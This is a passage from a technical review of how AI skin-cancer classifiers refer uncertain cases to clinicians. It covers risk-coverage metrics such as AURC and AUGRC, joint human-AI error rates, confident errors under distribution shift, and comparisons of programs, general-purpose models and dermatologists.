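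The effect can be much larger between clinics. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, tested a system that reads ultrasound images of thyroid lumps. It advises against a needle biopsy, recommends one, or refers the image to a radiologist. They held its behaviour on cancers and on benign lumps fixed and recalculated the results for different mixes of patients. As the share of cancers rose from 5% to 70%, negative predictive value fell from 99.95% to 97.93%, and the share of biopsy recommendations that were for cancers rose from 29% to 95%.

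Results also look too good when researchers choose the confidence cut-off on the test data. Suppose five of the ten melanomas missed among the retained lesions have confidence scores just above the cut-off. Someone who can see the labels could raise the cut-off slightly and refer those five, which would lift sensitivity on the retained cases from 90% to 94.7%. In the next 10,000 lesions, the misses would have different scores, and much of the gain would probably disappear.

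To avoid this, Sadib and colleagues divided their 5,000 images into separate groups: 3,000 for training, 400 for deciding when to stop training, 200 for calibration, 400 for choosing cut-offs and 1,000 for testing. They repeated the process five times, so that each image was in the test group once. Even so, the cancer probability below which the system could advise against a biopsy ranged from 0.01 to 0.38 across the five repeats, and the share of images it referred ranged from 23% to 39%. They had chosen the cut-offs to give a negative predictive value of at least 98%, but on the test images it averaged 97.8%. Four hundred images seem too few to set such a cut-off precisely, and a melanoma dataset of that size would contain far fewer cancers.

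Error rates on retained lesions can also mislead when a table compares programs at different levels of coverage. Suppose a rival program answers 9,000 of the 10,000 lesions and gets 540 wrong. Its 6% error rate looks worse than the original program's 5.1%. But if the rival's 8,000 most confident answers contain only 320 of those errors, its error rate at the original program's coverage is 4%, and it is the better program. Readers can't make this check on Kim and colleagues' results, which don't include coverage on the test images.

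Finally, some researchers, including Kim and colleagues, count every error the program would have made on a referred case as an error avoided. The program in the cohort would have made 605 errors on the lesions it referred, made up of 20 missed melanomas and 585 false alarms. A clinician with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% would make 400 errors on the same lesions. Referral would prevent 205 errors, about a third of the 605 counted as avoided, and would not reduce the number of missed melanomas.

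### Unclear results in older tests

Medical tests without AI also produce results that nobody can classify, such as a scan too poor to read. Shinkins (2013) found that researchers studying test accuracy often overlook these results, and warned that leaving them out can mislead readers about how accurate and useful a test is. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends reporting positive, negative and indeterminate results in separate rows, as in the cohort's table. It also recommends a strict rule called "intention to diagnose", which counts an indeterminate result as a miss if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if not.

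Under this rule, the cohort's program has a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 76.6%. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* applies the same rule to ChatGPT's assessments of 300 ovarian masses. Its main analysis counts inconclusive answers as errors, and a second analysis excludes them, so readers can see how much the exclusion changes the results.

The intention-to-diagnose rule may be too harsh. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* reanalysed 26 studies of heart CT scans with a statistical model that accounts for patients with unreadable scans. Its estimates were close to those obtained by excluding these patients, while the intention-to-diagnose rule gave lower ones. Exclusion is harder to defend for a melanoma classifier, because it refers the lesions it is most likely to get wrong. But counting every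 referral as an error is also wrong, because a clinician will diagnose many of the referred lesions correctly. Depending on the clinician, the overall sensitivity in the cohort could be 75% or 92.5%, and a patient can't work out which from the 90% on retained cases or the 45% under the intention-to-diagnose rule.

### The risk-coverage curve

One cut-off gives one error rate at one level of coverage. To compare programs fairly, researchers rank each program's predictions from most to least confident and calculate the error rate as they retain more and more of them. Plotting this error rate, or risk, against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve. There are two ways to calculate the risk:

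selective risk = errors on retained cases / number of retained cases

generalized risk = errors on retained cases / number of all cases

In the cohort, the program misses 10 melanomas and raises 395 false alarms on its retained lesions, for a total of 405 errors. Its selective risk is 405 errors over the 8,000 retained lesions, or 5.06%, and its generalized risk is 405 over all 10,000, or 4.05%. Generalized risk always equals selective risk multiplied by coverage, which is 0.8 here. When the program answers every case, both risks are 10.1%.

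*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) explains when to use selective risk and when to use generalized risk. Selective risk suits a patient whose lesion the program has already classified, because it gives the chance that the classification is wrong. Generalized risk applies before anyone knows whether the program will classify the lesion or refer it to a clinician. It gives the chance that the program will misclassify the lesion without referring it.

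### AURC and AUGRC

Researchers often reduce the curve to a single number by averaging the risk over every level of coverage. This average equals the area under the curve. For selective risk it is called AURC, and for generalized risk AUGRC:

AURC = ∫ selective risk(c) dc, for coverage c from 0 to 1

AUGRC = ∫ generalized risk(c) dc, for coverage c from 0 to 1

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues that the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better, should be the main measure of a confidence score. The usual alternative, error-detection AUC, measures only how well the score ranks correct predictions above errors. Some methods change the classifier as well as the confidence score. If such a method makes the classifier worse by adding mistakes that are easy to spot, its error-detection AUC can go up.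 AURC takes account of the classifier's accuracy as well as the ranking.

Two years later, several of the same researchers proposed replacing AURC with AUGRC because AURC gives a very large weight to the few most confident errors. If the program's most confident prediction is wrong, selective risk is 100% when only that prediction is retained, and the error keeps it high while few cases are retained.

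The table compares two imaginary programs that each make 20 predictions.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the errors (1 = most confident) | 1, 20 | 9, 10, 11 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Error-detection AUC | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| AURC | 0.182 | 0.116 |
| AUGRC | 0.053 | 0.083 |

Program B is less accurate than program A and ranks its errors slightly worse, yet its AURC is better. AUGRC correctly rates program A higher. Traub and colleagues found the same problem with AURC on everyday photographs, where the method with lower accuracy and poorer ranking had the better AURC. The most confident errors in that case were on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images. Melanoma datasets also contain some wrong labels, and one wrong label on a lesion that a program classifies confidently could noticeably worsen its AURC. In a comparison of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching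 from AURC to AUGRC changed the three best scores on five of them.

Traub and colleagues also derive a formula that separates the two things AUGRC measures. If a is accuracy and D is error-detection AUC, then:

AUGRC = (1 − D) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

For the skin lesion results of Koole and colleagues, the formula gives an AUGRC of about 0.0136 for the plain network and 0.0103 for the deep ensemble. A network with the ensemble's accuracy and the plain network's ranking would have an AUGRC of 0.0109, so about four fifths of the ensemble's advantage comes from making fewer errors and the rest from ranking them better.

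AURC and AUGRC often rank scores the same way. In the thyroid study, the highest class probability ranked ahead of two measures of disagreement within an ensemble on both metrics. Sadib and colleagues still kept one of the disagreement measures as their main score because they had set out to test it.

Neither area distinguishes a missed cancer from a false alarm when it is based on a simple count of errors. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) compared a single network with an ensemble of two on 917 images of cervical cells. The ensemble reduced AURC from 0.0045 to 0.0022 and total errors from 31 to 25, but it missed 14 abnormal images, while the single network missed 10. In cancer screening, many doctors would prefer the single network despite its worse AURC.

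The same study reports how many predictions each program could retain before its first error. The ensemble could retain 72.8% and the single network only 18.3%. This measure is easy to understand but fragile, because it depends on one image. The single network's first error came after about 168 predictions, and a different label for that image would have changed the result.

Albzour and Lam suggest weighting errors by their clinical consequences instead of just counting them. AUGRC allows this because Traub and colleagues designed it to work with penalties other than a simple error count. A melanoma study could, for example, count each missed melanoma as ten errors. But even a weighted AUGRC would cover only the program's mistakes, not what happens to the referred cases.

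### The joint error rate

For most classifiers, the error rate on retained cases keeps falling as the program refuses more. If that were all that mattered, the best program would refuse almost everything. Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, make this objection and propose counting the clinician's errors as well:

joint error rate = (program's errors on retained cases + clinician's errors on referred cases) / number of all cases

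A joint risk-coverage curve plots the combined error rate of the program and the clinician against coverage, the share of cases the program keeps. It runs from the clinician's error rate at 0% coverage, where the clinician reads every case, to the program's own error rate at 100%. If the program chose its referrals at random, the curve would be a straight line between these two points. A useful confidence score lowers the curve below that line, and sometimes the combined error rate falls below both the clinician's and the program's.

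The next table applies this to the cohort, assuming that the clinician has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity on easy and hard lesions alike.

| Coverage | Program's errors | Clinician's errors | Joint error rate | Joint error rate with random referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,010 | 0 | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| 80% | 405 | 400 | 8.05% | 12.1% |
| 0% | 0 | 2,000 | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Referring the 2,000 least certain lesions lowers the joint error rate, but referring all 10,000 would nearly double it. Further referrals raise the joint error rate once the clinician would make more errors than the program on the next group of lesions. The retained error rate does not show this increase, because it continues to fall.

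Konuk and colleagues tested the idea on ovarian tumours, using 17,119 ultrasound images of 3,652 patients from 20 centres in eight countries. Tissue examination had established whether each tumour was cancer. Sixty-six doctors, half with more than five years' experience, assessed the examinations, with about 14 assessing each one. With so many independent readings, the researchers could work out what doctors would have decided on any set of cases that a program referred.

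They trained networks on 3,097 patients and tested them on 278, using seven methods that included a plain network, Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble. In two further tests, they held out either two hospitals or 15 types of ultrasound machine. Besides the error rate, they calculated a joint F1 score, which ignores correct benign verdicts:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

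At its best coverage (the share of cases the program answers), every combination of program and doctors did better than either alone. On images from unfamiliar machines, F1 was about 4% higher than for either alone, and the doctors spent 75% less time reading. Referring more cases than at the best coverage made the results worse. The best coverage was 60% for one method and 95% for another. The programs needed to refer more cases to do well in unfamiliar hospitals and on unfamiliar machines.

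The methods performed similarly. Their joint F1, averaged over coverage from 50% to 100%, ranged from about 0.78 to 0.79 on patients from familiar hospitals and from 0.73 to 0.76 on patients from unfamiliar ones, where the ensemble did best. In the familiar hospitals, the plain network scored close to the more complex methods, as it did in most of the earlier comparisons of confidence scores.

Konuk and colleagues also tested an arrangement in which the program and a less experienced doctor both assessed every patient, and an expert decided when they disagreed or the program gave no answer. This made the results more stable across methods and levels of coverage, but took more of the doctors' time.

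The finding that the combination beats both the program and the doctors is weaker than it sounds. The joint curve runs from the program deciding every case to the doctors deciding every case, so its best point can never be worse than either alone. The researchers appear to have picked the best coverage on the test patients, which is the same mistake as choosing a cut-off on test data. They acknowledge that a cut-off chosen on one set of patients may not work on images from elsewhere, so the size of the improvement in new patients is uncertain. The finding that referring too many cases does harm is easier to believe, because this must happen wherever the program is more accurate than the doctors on its high-confidence cases.

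The doctors had also assessed the examinations as part of a full set, not as a queue of cases a program had flagged as difficult. Konuk and colleagues say properly testing many such arrangements would require either following doctors' real decisions as they make them or using a reliable simulation.

A joint error rate can still fall when more melanomas are missed. In the cohort, a clinician with 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity would lower the joint error rate from 10.1% to 8.25% and raise F1 from 0.25 to 0.27. Missed melanomas would rise from 30 to 50, but both measures would improve because false alarms would fall by much more. For melanoma, researchers should plot joint sensitivity and joint specificity separately.

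### What a paper should report

The thyroid study is a good model for reporting the program's part of the work. Of 3,574 cancer images, the system advised against a biopsy for 14, referred 708 and recommended a biopsy for 2,852. Sadib and colleagues do not count a referral as a detection. These counts give a sensitivity of 99.5% on the retained cancers, but the system recommended a biopsy for only 79.8% of all cancers.

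In a second test, on 614 images from another collection, the system advised against a biopsy only six times. All six lumps were benign, which gives a negative predictive value of 100%, but the system referred 83.7% of the images. No radiologist read the referred images in either test, so the study can't show how many cancers the system and radiologists would have found together.

A paper on referral for melanoma should report:

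- the number of melanomas and benign lesions that the program called melanoma, called benign and referred
- AUC, sensitivity and specificity for the same program on all cases and on the retained cases
- which data the researchers used to choose the cut-offs, and the coverage those cut-offs gave on the test set
- a risk-coverage curve with its AUGRC, and comparisons between programs at the same coverage
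- predictive values at the share of melanomas expected in the clinic that would use the program
- the program's own sensitivity on the referred melanomas, which is the clinician's break-even point
- the melanomas missed and false alarms raised by program and clinician together, compared with each working alone

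## When is a model confident and wrong?

A silent failure is a wrong prediction with a high confidence score. Referral can't correct it, because a program refers only the lesions with the lowest confidence scores. If a program gives a melanoma a 1% chance of being melanoma, it classifies the lesion as benign and no clinician looks at the image.

In the previous section's cohort, the program classified 10 of the 200 melanomas as benign without referring them. Overall sensitivity could therefore be at most 95%, even if clinicians diagnosed every referred lesion correctly.

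Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) point out in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* that good calibration doesn't prevent silent failures. If a calibrated program gives each of 1,000 lesions a 99% chance of being benign, about 10 of them will be malignant, and the program won't refer any of those 10 to a clinician.

With a stricter confidence cut-off, a clinic refers some wrong predictions it would otherwise have missed, but catching a particular error can require a great many referrals. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, ranked a network's predictions on 100 dermoscopy images by confidence, and the eighth most confident was wrong. A clinic would have had to refer 93 of the 100 lesions to include that one.

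Switching to another confidence score may not help much either, because the five methods that Koole and colleagues compared tended to give high uncertainty to the same lesions. Correlations between the methods' entropy scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. The comparison also used test images from the same sources as the training images, but Bungert and colleagues attribute most failures to distribution shift, a difference between the images used to train a model and those it is given in use.

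### Diseases missing from the training data

A network with eight possible diagnoses has to divide its probability among those eight, even if the image shows a scar. The 2019 ISIC challenge tested this with a ninth class, "none of the others", mostly scars and inflammatory conditions such as eczema. In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) analysed the entries of 64 teams on 8,238 test images.

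The 25 best programs recognised only 11% of the images in the ninth class, the rate expected from guessing among nine classes. Teams tried several approaches, including entropy. The winning team trained a model on extra pictures of healthy skin, warts and cysts, but its program recognised only 1.6% of the images in the ninth class.

Eighteen dermatologists classified 1,269 of the test images. The table compares the share they got right with the programs' results.

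| Diagnosis | Dermatologists | All programs | Best three programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Ordinary mole | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 70% | 80% | 91% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 65% | 31% | 62% |
| Actinic keratosis | 43% | 44% | 83% |
| Benign keratosis | 48% | 37% | 43% |
| Dermatofibroma | 50% | 33% | 73% |
| Vascular lesion | 83% | 46% | 79% |
| Not in the training data | 26% | 6% | 1% |

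The best three programs matched or beat the dermatologists on most known diagnoses, but they almost never recognised an unfamiliar one. The dermatologists did better on the unfamiliar diagnoses, but were still right only about a quarter of the time.

The 25 best programs called 47% of the unfamiliar images malignant, usually labeling them basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that is pink like many scars and inflamed patches. Most of the harm from these errors would be unnecessary biopsies. None of the unfamiliar images showed cancer, so the results don't show how often a program would call an unfamiliar cancer benign.

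Young and colleagues found a similar problem with a network trained only on melanomas and moles. When they tested it on 132 actinic keratoses (rough patches caused by sun damage) and 1,518 seborrheic keratoses, it was about as confident that these were melanomas as it was about real melanomas. They also trained networks that could decline to classify an image, but those networks declined the unfamiliar lesions no more often than they declined melanomas.

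Models can also be wrong about unusual forms of a familiar disease. The 25 best programs in the challenge identified 71% of pigmented melanomas but only 46% of those without pigment, and they labelled 27% of the unpigmented ones as basal cell carcinomas. Labelling a melanoma as a mole is more dangerous, because a patient diagnosed with basal cell carcinoma would still need treatment. On average, the programs labelled 14% of all melanomas as moles. Some of those errors would have had low confidence scores and could have been referred, so fewer than 14% of melanomas were confidently labelled as moles.

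### New hospitals, cameras and image faults

The highest balanced accuracy in the 2019 challenge was 82.0% on the HAM10000 test images but only 58.8% on those from Barcelona, a collection meant to be closer to clinical practice. The ninth class explains only part of this gap. The median across all entries was 68% on HAM10000, 49% on the Barcelona images without the ninth class, and 42% with it. Both collections also supplied training images, so accuracy might fall further at a hospital that supplied none.

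Results also varied within HAM10000. On images from one of its sources, the 25 best programs identified 99% of the moles and none of the melanomas. Combalia and colleagues suggest that such gaps arise because the sources have different mixes of moles and melanomas. If nearly every lesion from a source is a mole, a network that recognises that source's images can do well in training by calling them all moles. This source may have had very few melanomas, since all 25 programs missed every one.

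Bungert and colleagues tested confidence scores under distribution shift. They pooled images from ISIC 2020, HAM10000, PH2 and the 7-point dataset, and trained networks to label lesions benign or malignant. To imitate a new hospital, they left all images from either a New York cancer centre or the Barcelona hospital out of training, then tested on them. They did the same with two types of lesion, benign keratosis-like lesions and actinic keratoses, which they counted as malignant. In a third test, they changed the images' brightness, blurred or distorted them, or added noise.

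The table gives AURC, the average error rate on retained lesions, as a percentage. Lower is better.

| Confidence score | Familiar images | Altered images | New hospital | Unseen lesion types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.544 | 0.913 | 0.799 | 49.3 |
| ConfidNet (an added network that learns confidence) | 0.581 | 0.979 | 0.806 | 51.1 |
| Deep Gamblers (learned option to refuse) | 0.814 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 46.8 |
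| DeVries and Taylor's learned confidence | 0.801 | 1.08 | 0.882 | 45.5 |

With the highest class probability as the confidence score, AURC was 47% higher on images from a new hospital, and 68% higher on altered images, than on familiar images. On unseen lesion types, about half of the retained predictions were wrong on average, and no other score did much better. Bungert and colleagues conclude that none of the scores they tested can reliably prevent silent failures.

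The figures in the first three columns are low, but a network could miss many melanomas and still have a low error rate, because most of the pooled images come from the 2020 dataset, which has very few melanomas. The last column is a severe test, but neither of the withheld lesion types is melanoma. The benchmark also provides little evidence about Monte Carlo dropout on dermoscopy images. The method's results on these images were identical to the plain network's in every column, which suggests that dropout wasn't changing the predictions.

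The New York images show how images from a new hospital can cause silent failures. Some of the malignant lesions there were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training images, so the network placed them among the benign lesions and classified them as benign with high confidence. Brightening a photograph could have the same effect by making a malignant lesion look paler and smoother.

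The best confidence score also depended on the hospital. DeVries and Taylor's learned confidence did better than every other score when New York was the new hospital, but not when Barcelona was. So a clinic can't assume the score that worked best elsewhere will work best on its own images.

### Small changes and overconfidence

A program may give different answers for the same lesion. Young and colleagues first checked that their networks distinguished melanomas from moles about as well as dermatologists did. They then rotated or flipped the test images, or changed their brightness and contrast. Depending on the test set, these changes led to wrong labels for 6.5% to 22% of the lesions, even though the training images had included the same kinds of change.

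The changes moved the melanoma probability by a median of only 0.014, so many of the affected lesions were probably close to the threshold. That threshold was 0.209 for lesions sent to a San Francisco veterans' hospital for remote diagnosis, and was chosen to match dermatologists' sensitivity. A lesion with a melanoma probability of 0.20 would be labelled benign with a confidence of 0.80, although a tiny change to the photograph could reverse the label. When a clinic uses a threshold well below 0.5, the highest class probability is a poor guide to which lesions are borderline, and distance from the threshold would be a better one.

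Results also varied between photographs of the same lesion taken at a single appointment. Of the 79 lesions from the veterans' hospital with more than one photograph, 24 (30%) scored above the threshold in one photograph and below it in another. The photographs sometimes differed in angle or magnification, so this was a harder test than rotating one image. A clinic that takes only one photograph of each lesion would not see the disagreement.

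The network was also overconfident on these lesions. Young and colleagues had calibrated it by temperature scaling on images set aside during development. Based on its results on those images, they expected 90.7% accuracy on the veterans' hospital lesions, but it reached only 77.2%, making about two and a half times as many errors as expected. A clinic that set its referral cut-off by Chow's rule, which assumes the model's probabilities are accurate, would have referred too few lesions.

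### Skin tone

Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*, tested whether images of dark skin fall outside the range of a network's training data. Their network had learned to separate melanoma from other lesions using HAM10000, most of whose patients have light skin. As in other distance methods, a list of numbers from inside the network describes each image. Attia and Mukherjee found the 64 main directions in which these lists vary across the training images, and calculated how much of a new image's difference from the average those directions explain:

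R² = 1 − (unexplained distance)² / (total distance from the average)²

If an image is 10 units from the average and 2 units remain unexplained, R² is 1 − 4/100, or 0.96. If 3 units remain unexplained, R² is 0.91. The cut-off was set at 0.943, which 95% of a separate set of HAM10000 images passed.

Of the 100 dark-skin images from the ISIC Archive, 63% passed, compared with 93.3% of 342 control images. Skin tone may not be the whole reason. Only the control images came from HAM10000, so the cameras and clinics also differed.

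The main network, trained on equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions, was right on 84.8% of the controls and 64.0% of the dark-skin images. But a second network, trained on all the available images, did better on the dark-skin images (82.0%) than on the controls (74.3%). Neither result is precise, because there were only 100 dark-skin images.

Attia and Mukherjee replaced the skin around each of 150 lesions with six artificial tones to isolate the effect of skin tone. The main network's label changed in 19.8% of cases. For one harmless lesion, a darker background raised the melanoma probability from 0.46 to 0.90. The label went from right to wrong, and the network's confidence in it rose from 0.54 to 0.90. A clinic that referred cases with confidence below 0.8 would have referred the original image but not the altered one.

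Some of the label changes may have come from the editing, because the software's lesion outlines only roughly matched dermatologists'. Still, retraining the network on images with replaced backgrounds reduced the share of changed labels to 5.4%, which suggests that the first network had been using the surrounding skin as a clue. The retrained network was hardly more accurate on the real dark-skin images, at 66.0%.

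Clinics can't easily check for such errors by estimating skin tone from the photographs. Attia and Mukherjee tried a standard formula for this, but it often classed images as dark because of shadows, hair or the lesion's pigment. A clinician would need to record each patient's skin type instead.

### General-purpose models

Patients and doctors can also show a photograph to a general-purpose AI model, which may give a diagnosis and a confidence level in words. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (October 2026), the dermatologist Lynch tested two of the most capable models then available, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. For comparison, Lynch fine-tuned Inception v3, a convolutional network Google published in 2015, on 68,011 ISIC images.

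The test used 200 lesions from MILK10k, all diagnosed by histopathology. For each lesion, the models received a close-up photograph and a dermoscopy image, with no patient history, and chose among six diagnoses. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 could also answer "unsure". Lynch had removed the test lesions and all other images of the same patients from Inception v3's training data.

| Diagnosis | Lesions | GPT-6 Astra correct | Claude Fable 5.1 correct | Inception v3 correct |
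|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 30 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 25 | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 25 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis | 20 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Ordinary mole | 50 | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrheic keratosis | 50 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| All | 200 | 84 | 85 | 125 |

Inception v3's overall lead is too large to be due to chance, but the differences on 30 melanomas could be due to chance. Biopsied lesions are also harder to diagnose than most lesions.

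GPT-6 Astra identified every basal cell carcinoma partly because it gave that diagnosis so often. It used the label for 75 lesions, including 14 of the 30 melanomas. It diagnosed one melanoma with very little pigment as basal cell carcinoma with a stated confidence of 95%. A referral rule based on stated confidence would not have referred this case to a clinician, although a patient told they had basal cell carcinoma would probably still have had the lesion biopsied or removed.

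Both general-purpose models made a more dangerous mistake on a melanoma of the ear less than 0.8 mm thick. They classified it as a seborrheic keratosis and cleared the patient for discharge. Inception v3 classified it correctly. But of the 17 melanomas that Inception v3 got wrong, it classified eight as moles and six as seborrheic keratoses, so its most likely diagnosis was benign for almost half of all the melanomas. A clinic could catch some of these by acting on a fairly low melanoma probability instead of the most likely diagnosis.

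### Detecting unfamiliar images

A program can refer any image that differs too much from its training data, however confident the program is. The R² test by Attia and Mukherjee roughly indicates how many errors this would catch. The table shows the errors on the 100 dark-skin images, calculated from the accuracies they report.

| Network | Errors on all 100 images | Errors on the 37 flagged images | Errors on the 63 others |
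|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on equal numbers | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| Trained on all images | 18 | 9 | 9 |

For the first network, the test flagged two thirds of the errors. The error rate on the images it did not flag was 19%, not far above the 15% on the controls. For the second network, the test flagged only half of the errors, while flagging 37 images at random would catch about seven. The test used the first network's internal features, so a clinic should probably base such a test on the network that makes the diagnosis. The test would also refer 37% of these patients with dark skin but only about 7% of the control group.

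Detecting unfamiliar diseases has proved harder, as results on the ninth class in the 2019 challenge showed. Tests of this kind are unlikely to catch a melanoma that closely resembles a familiar mole. The malignant New York lesions that Bungert's network placed among the benign ones would probably pass such a test, because their features were well within the range of the training data.

### Checking image quality

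Young and colleagues suggest that a program should first check a photograph's focus, lighting and artefacts, then ask for a new one or refer the case if the image is inadequate. They did not test this. In the benchmark by Bungert and colleagues, AURC was higher (worse) on altered images than on clean ones (0.913 against 0.544), so such a check could prevent some errors. But the alterations were artificial, and the benefit in practice would depend on how many poor photographs a clinic takes.

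Taking several photographs would also reveal lesions whose label changes between pictures, like the 24 of 79 at the veterans' hospital, and the program could refer those. Neither check would catch a melanoma that looks benign in every sharp, well-lit photograph.

### Recalibrating at each site

Recalibration corrects overconfidence that affects a whole clinic. Young and colleagues recommend calibrating a program on patients like those it will assess, because calibration on their development images did not carry over to other test sets.

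Suppose a clinic refers every lesion with a confidence below 0.9. A z of 3 gives a confidence of 0.95, so the program does not refer the lesion. If the program is overconfident on local data and a temperature of 2 fits better, the same z gives 0.82 and the program refers it. This change turns some silent failures into referrals, along with many correct predictions.

If a clinic refers the least confident 20% of cases, recalibration doesn't change which lesions it refers, because their order by confidence stays the same. For errors caused by distribution shift, Rabanser and Papernot instead recommend adapting the model to the new data or giving more weight in training to images that resemble it.

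Each site also needs enough labelled lesions. If 2% of lesions are melanomas, 1,000 local lesions would include only about 20 melanomas, too few to check the probabilities the program assigns to melanomas it confidently calls benign.

### Auditing confident cases

A clinic can also have dermatologists review a random sample of the lesions that the program classified as benign with high confidence. Unlike the other defences, this review doesn't require knowing the cause of an error in advance. But missed melanomas are rare, so a small sample may contain none.

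In the cohort of 10,000, the program called 7,515 lesions benign, and 10 of them were melanomas. A random audit of 500 of the 7,515 would have about an even chance of missing all 10. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the clinic would need to audit about 1,950, almost as many as the program had referred.

An audit is much better at detecting a serious breakdown. If a new camera raised the number of missed melanomas from 10 to 100, a sample of 500 would include six or seven of them on average. But a sample of 500 with no melanomas would not prove the program was safe, because the full 7,515 could still contain about 40.

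These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every melanoma in the sample. A dermatologist who sees only the same image may miss some, especially if experts and the program tend to misjudge the same lesions. Photographing the audited lesions again a few months later could reveal some of the missed melanomas by their growth, but would delay those patients' treatment.

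## Do clinicians do better on the cases referred to them?

Referring a lesion reduces errors only if the clinician is more likely than the program to classify it correctly. Most studies compare clinicians and programs on whole sets of lesions, but referred lesions are harder than average for the program and may be harder for clinicians too. The little direct evidence suggests that clinicians do better than programs on referred lesions, but less well than they do on other lesions.

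### Average accuracy

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, published in 2024, covers 31 studies that compared AI with clinicians on dermoscopy images. AI outperformed clinicians in 19, matched them in nine and did worse in three. *Man, Machine, or Both?*, a 2026 commentary, cautions that reader studies use lesions that someone has already selected, cropped and diagnosed, unlike the lesions a doctor sees in a clinic.

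The *JAMA Dermatology* meta-analysis by Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues included only prospective studies, which collected images and diagnoses from patients in clinics. Nine of the 11 studies measured how well dermatologists detected melanoma, and five measured how well AI did.

| | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Specificity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 78.6% (67.5% to 88.1%) | 75.2% (63.3% to 84.3%) |
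| AI | 80.9% (63.6% to 94.5%) | 75.6% (64.5% to 85.6%) |

Dermatologists and programs had almost the same average sensitivity, but neither average is precise. Sensitivity ranged from 41.8% to 96.6% for dermatologists and from 16.4% to 100% for programs. The two averages also come largely from different patients. Three of the studies, led by MacLellan, Menzies and Winkler, tested dermatologists and programs on the same lesions. MacLellan's and Menzies's teams each tested two programs.

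| Study | Melanomas | Sensitivity: dermatologists | Sensitivity: AI | Specificity: dermatologists | Specificity: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacLellan | 59 | 96.6% | 88.1%, 83.1% | 29.3% | 78.8%, 75.3% |
| Menzies (experts) | 55 | 61.8% | 50.9%, 16.4% | 85.5% | 94.0%, 98.3% |
| Winkler | 38 | 84.2% | 81.6% | 72.1% | 88.9% |

Dermatologists missed fewer melanomas in all three studies, and the programs raised fewer false alarms. In Winkler's study, dermatologists missed only one fewer melanoma. MacLellan's team treated the dermatologists' advice on whether to remove a lesion as their diagnosis, which made their specificity look worse than it was. Part of the pattern is probably due to differences in caution rather than skill, since a lower threshold would have brought the programs' results closer to the dermatologists'.

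A second *JAMA Dermatology* study from 2026 compared AI with physicians at different levels of experience. LaGrego (2026), in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, describes how Anriot and colleagues tested 652 physicians on a bank of 1,117 cases. Each case included the patient's details, the lesion's history, an ordinary photograph and a dermoscopy image. The researchers deliberately included rare and difficult lesions and kept images of uneven quality. They also tested an older convolutional network and PanDerm, a large image model for dermatology. The table shows how often the physicians and models chose the correct diagnostic category out of nine.

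| Reader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Physicians with more than 10 years of dermoscopy experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopy image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with ordinary photographs and patient data | 66.3% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with less than 1 year of experience | 59.1% |
| Older convolutional network | 56.7% |

The image-only version of PanDerm did about as well as physicians with three to ten years of experience. It separated benign from malignant lesions better than physicians overall, with a specificity of 94% against 65% and a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82 against 0.65. If these figures describe the same readings, PanDerm's sensitivity was about 70% and the average physician's about 65%, so the average physician raised many more false alarms without catching more cancers. The most experienced physicians, however, had the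 highest sensitivity of all.

*Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) adds that many of the cancers PanDerm missed were acral (on the hands or feet). Most of the physicians were French, and few of the patients had dark skin.

If a clinic used PanDerm and referred lesions at random, sending them to physicians in their first year of dermoscopy would lower accuracy on those lesions by 13 percentage points, while sending them to the most experienced group would raise it by two. Referring the lesions on which PanDerm is least confident could do much better, but only if physicians keep most of their accuracy on those lesions.

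### Images that every network misclassified

Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, looked for images that are difficult for both networks and dermatologists. They divided the ISIC 2019 images into five parts and tested networks of five designs on each part after training them on the other four. All five designs misclassified the same 823 images. If the networks' errors had been unrelated, this would have happened to at most about three images.

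Six dermatologists, each with over 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of the difficult images and 80 controls that every network had classified correctly. They saw the images in random order, with some patient data but without the labels. Cino and colleagues compared the majority diagnosis with the label. They left out "other" answers and, from the difficult group, images that the dermatologists judged too poor to diagnose.

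| | Difficult images | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the comparison | 152 | 74 |
| Majority diagnosis matched the label | 45 (29.6%) | 49 (66.2%) |
| Match expected by chance | 23.1% | 12.7% |
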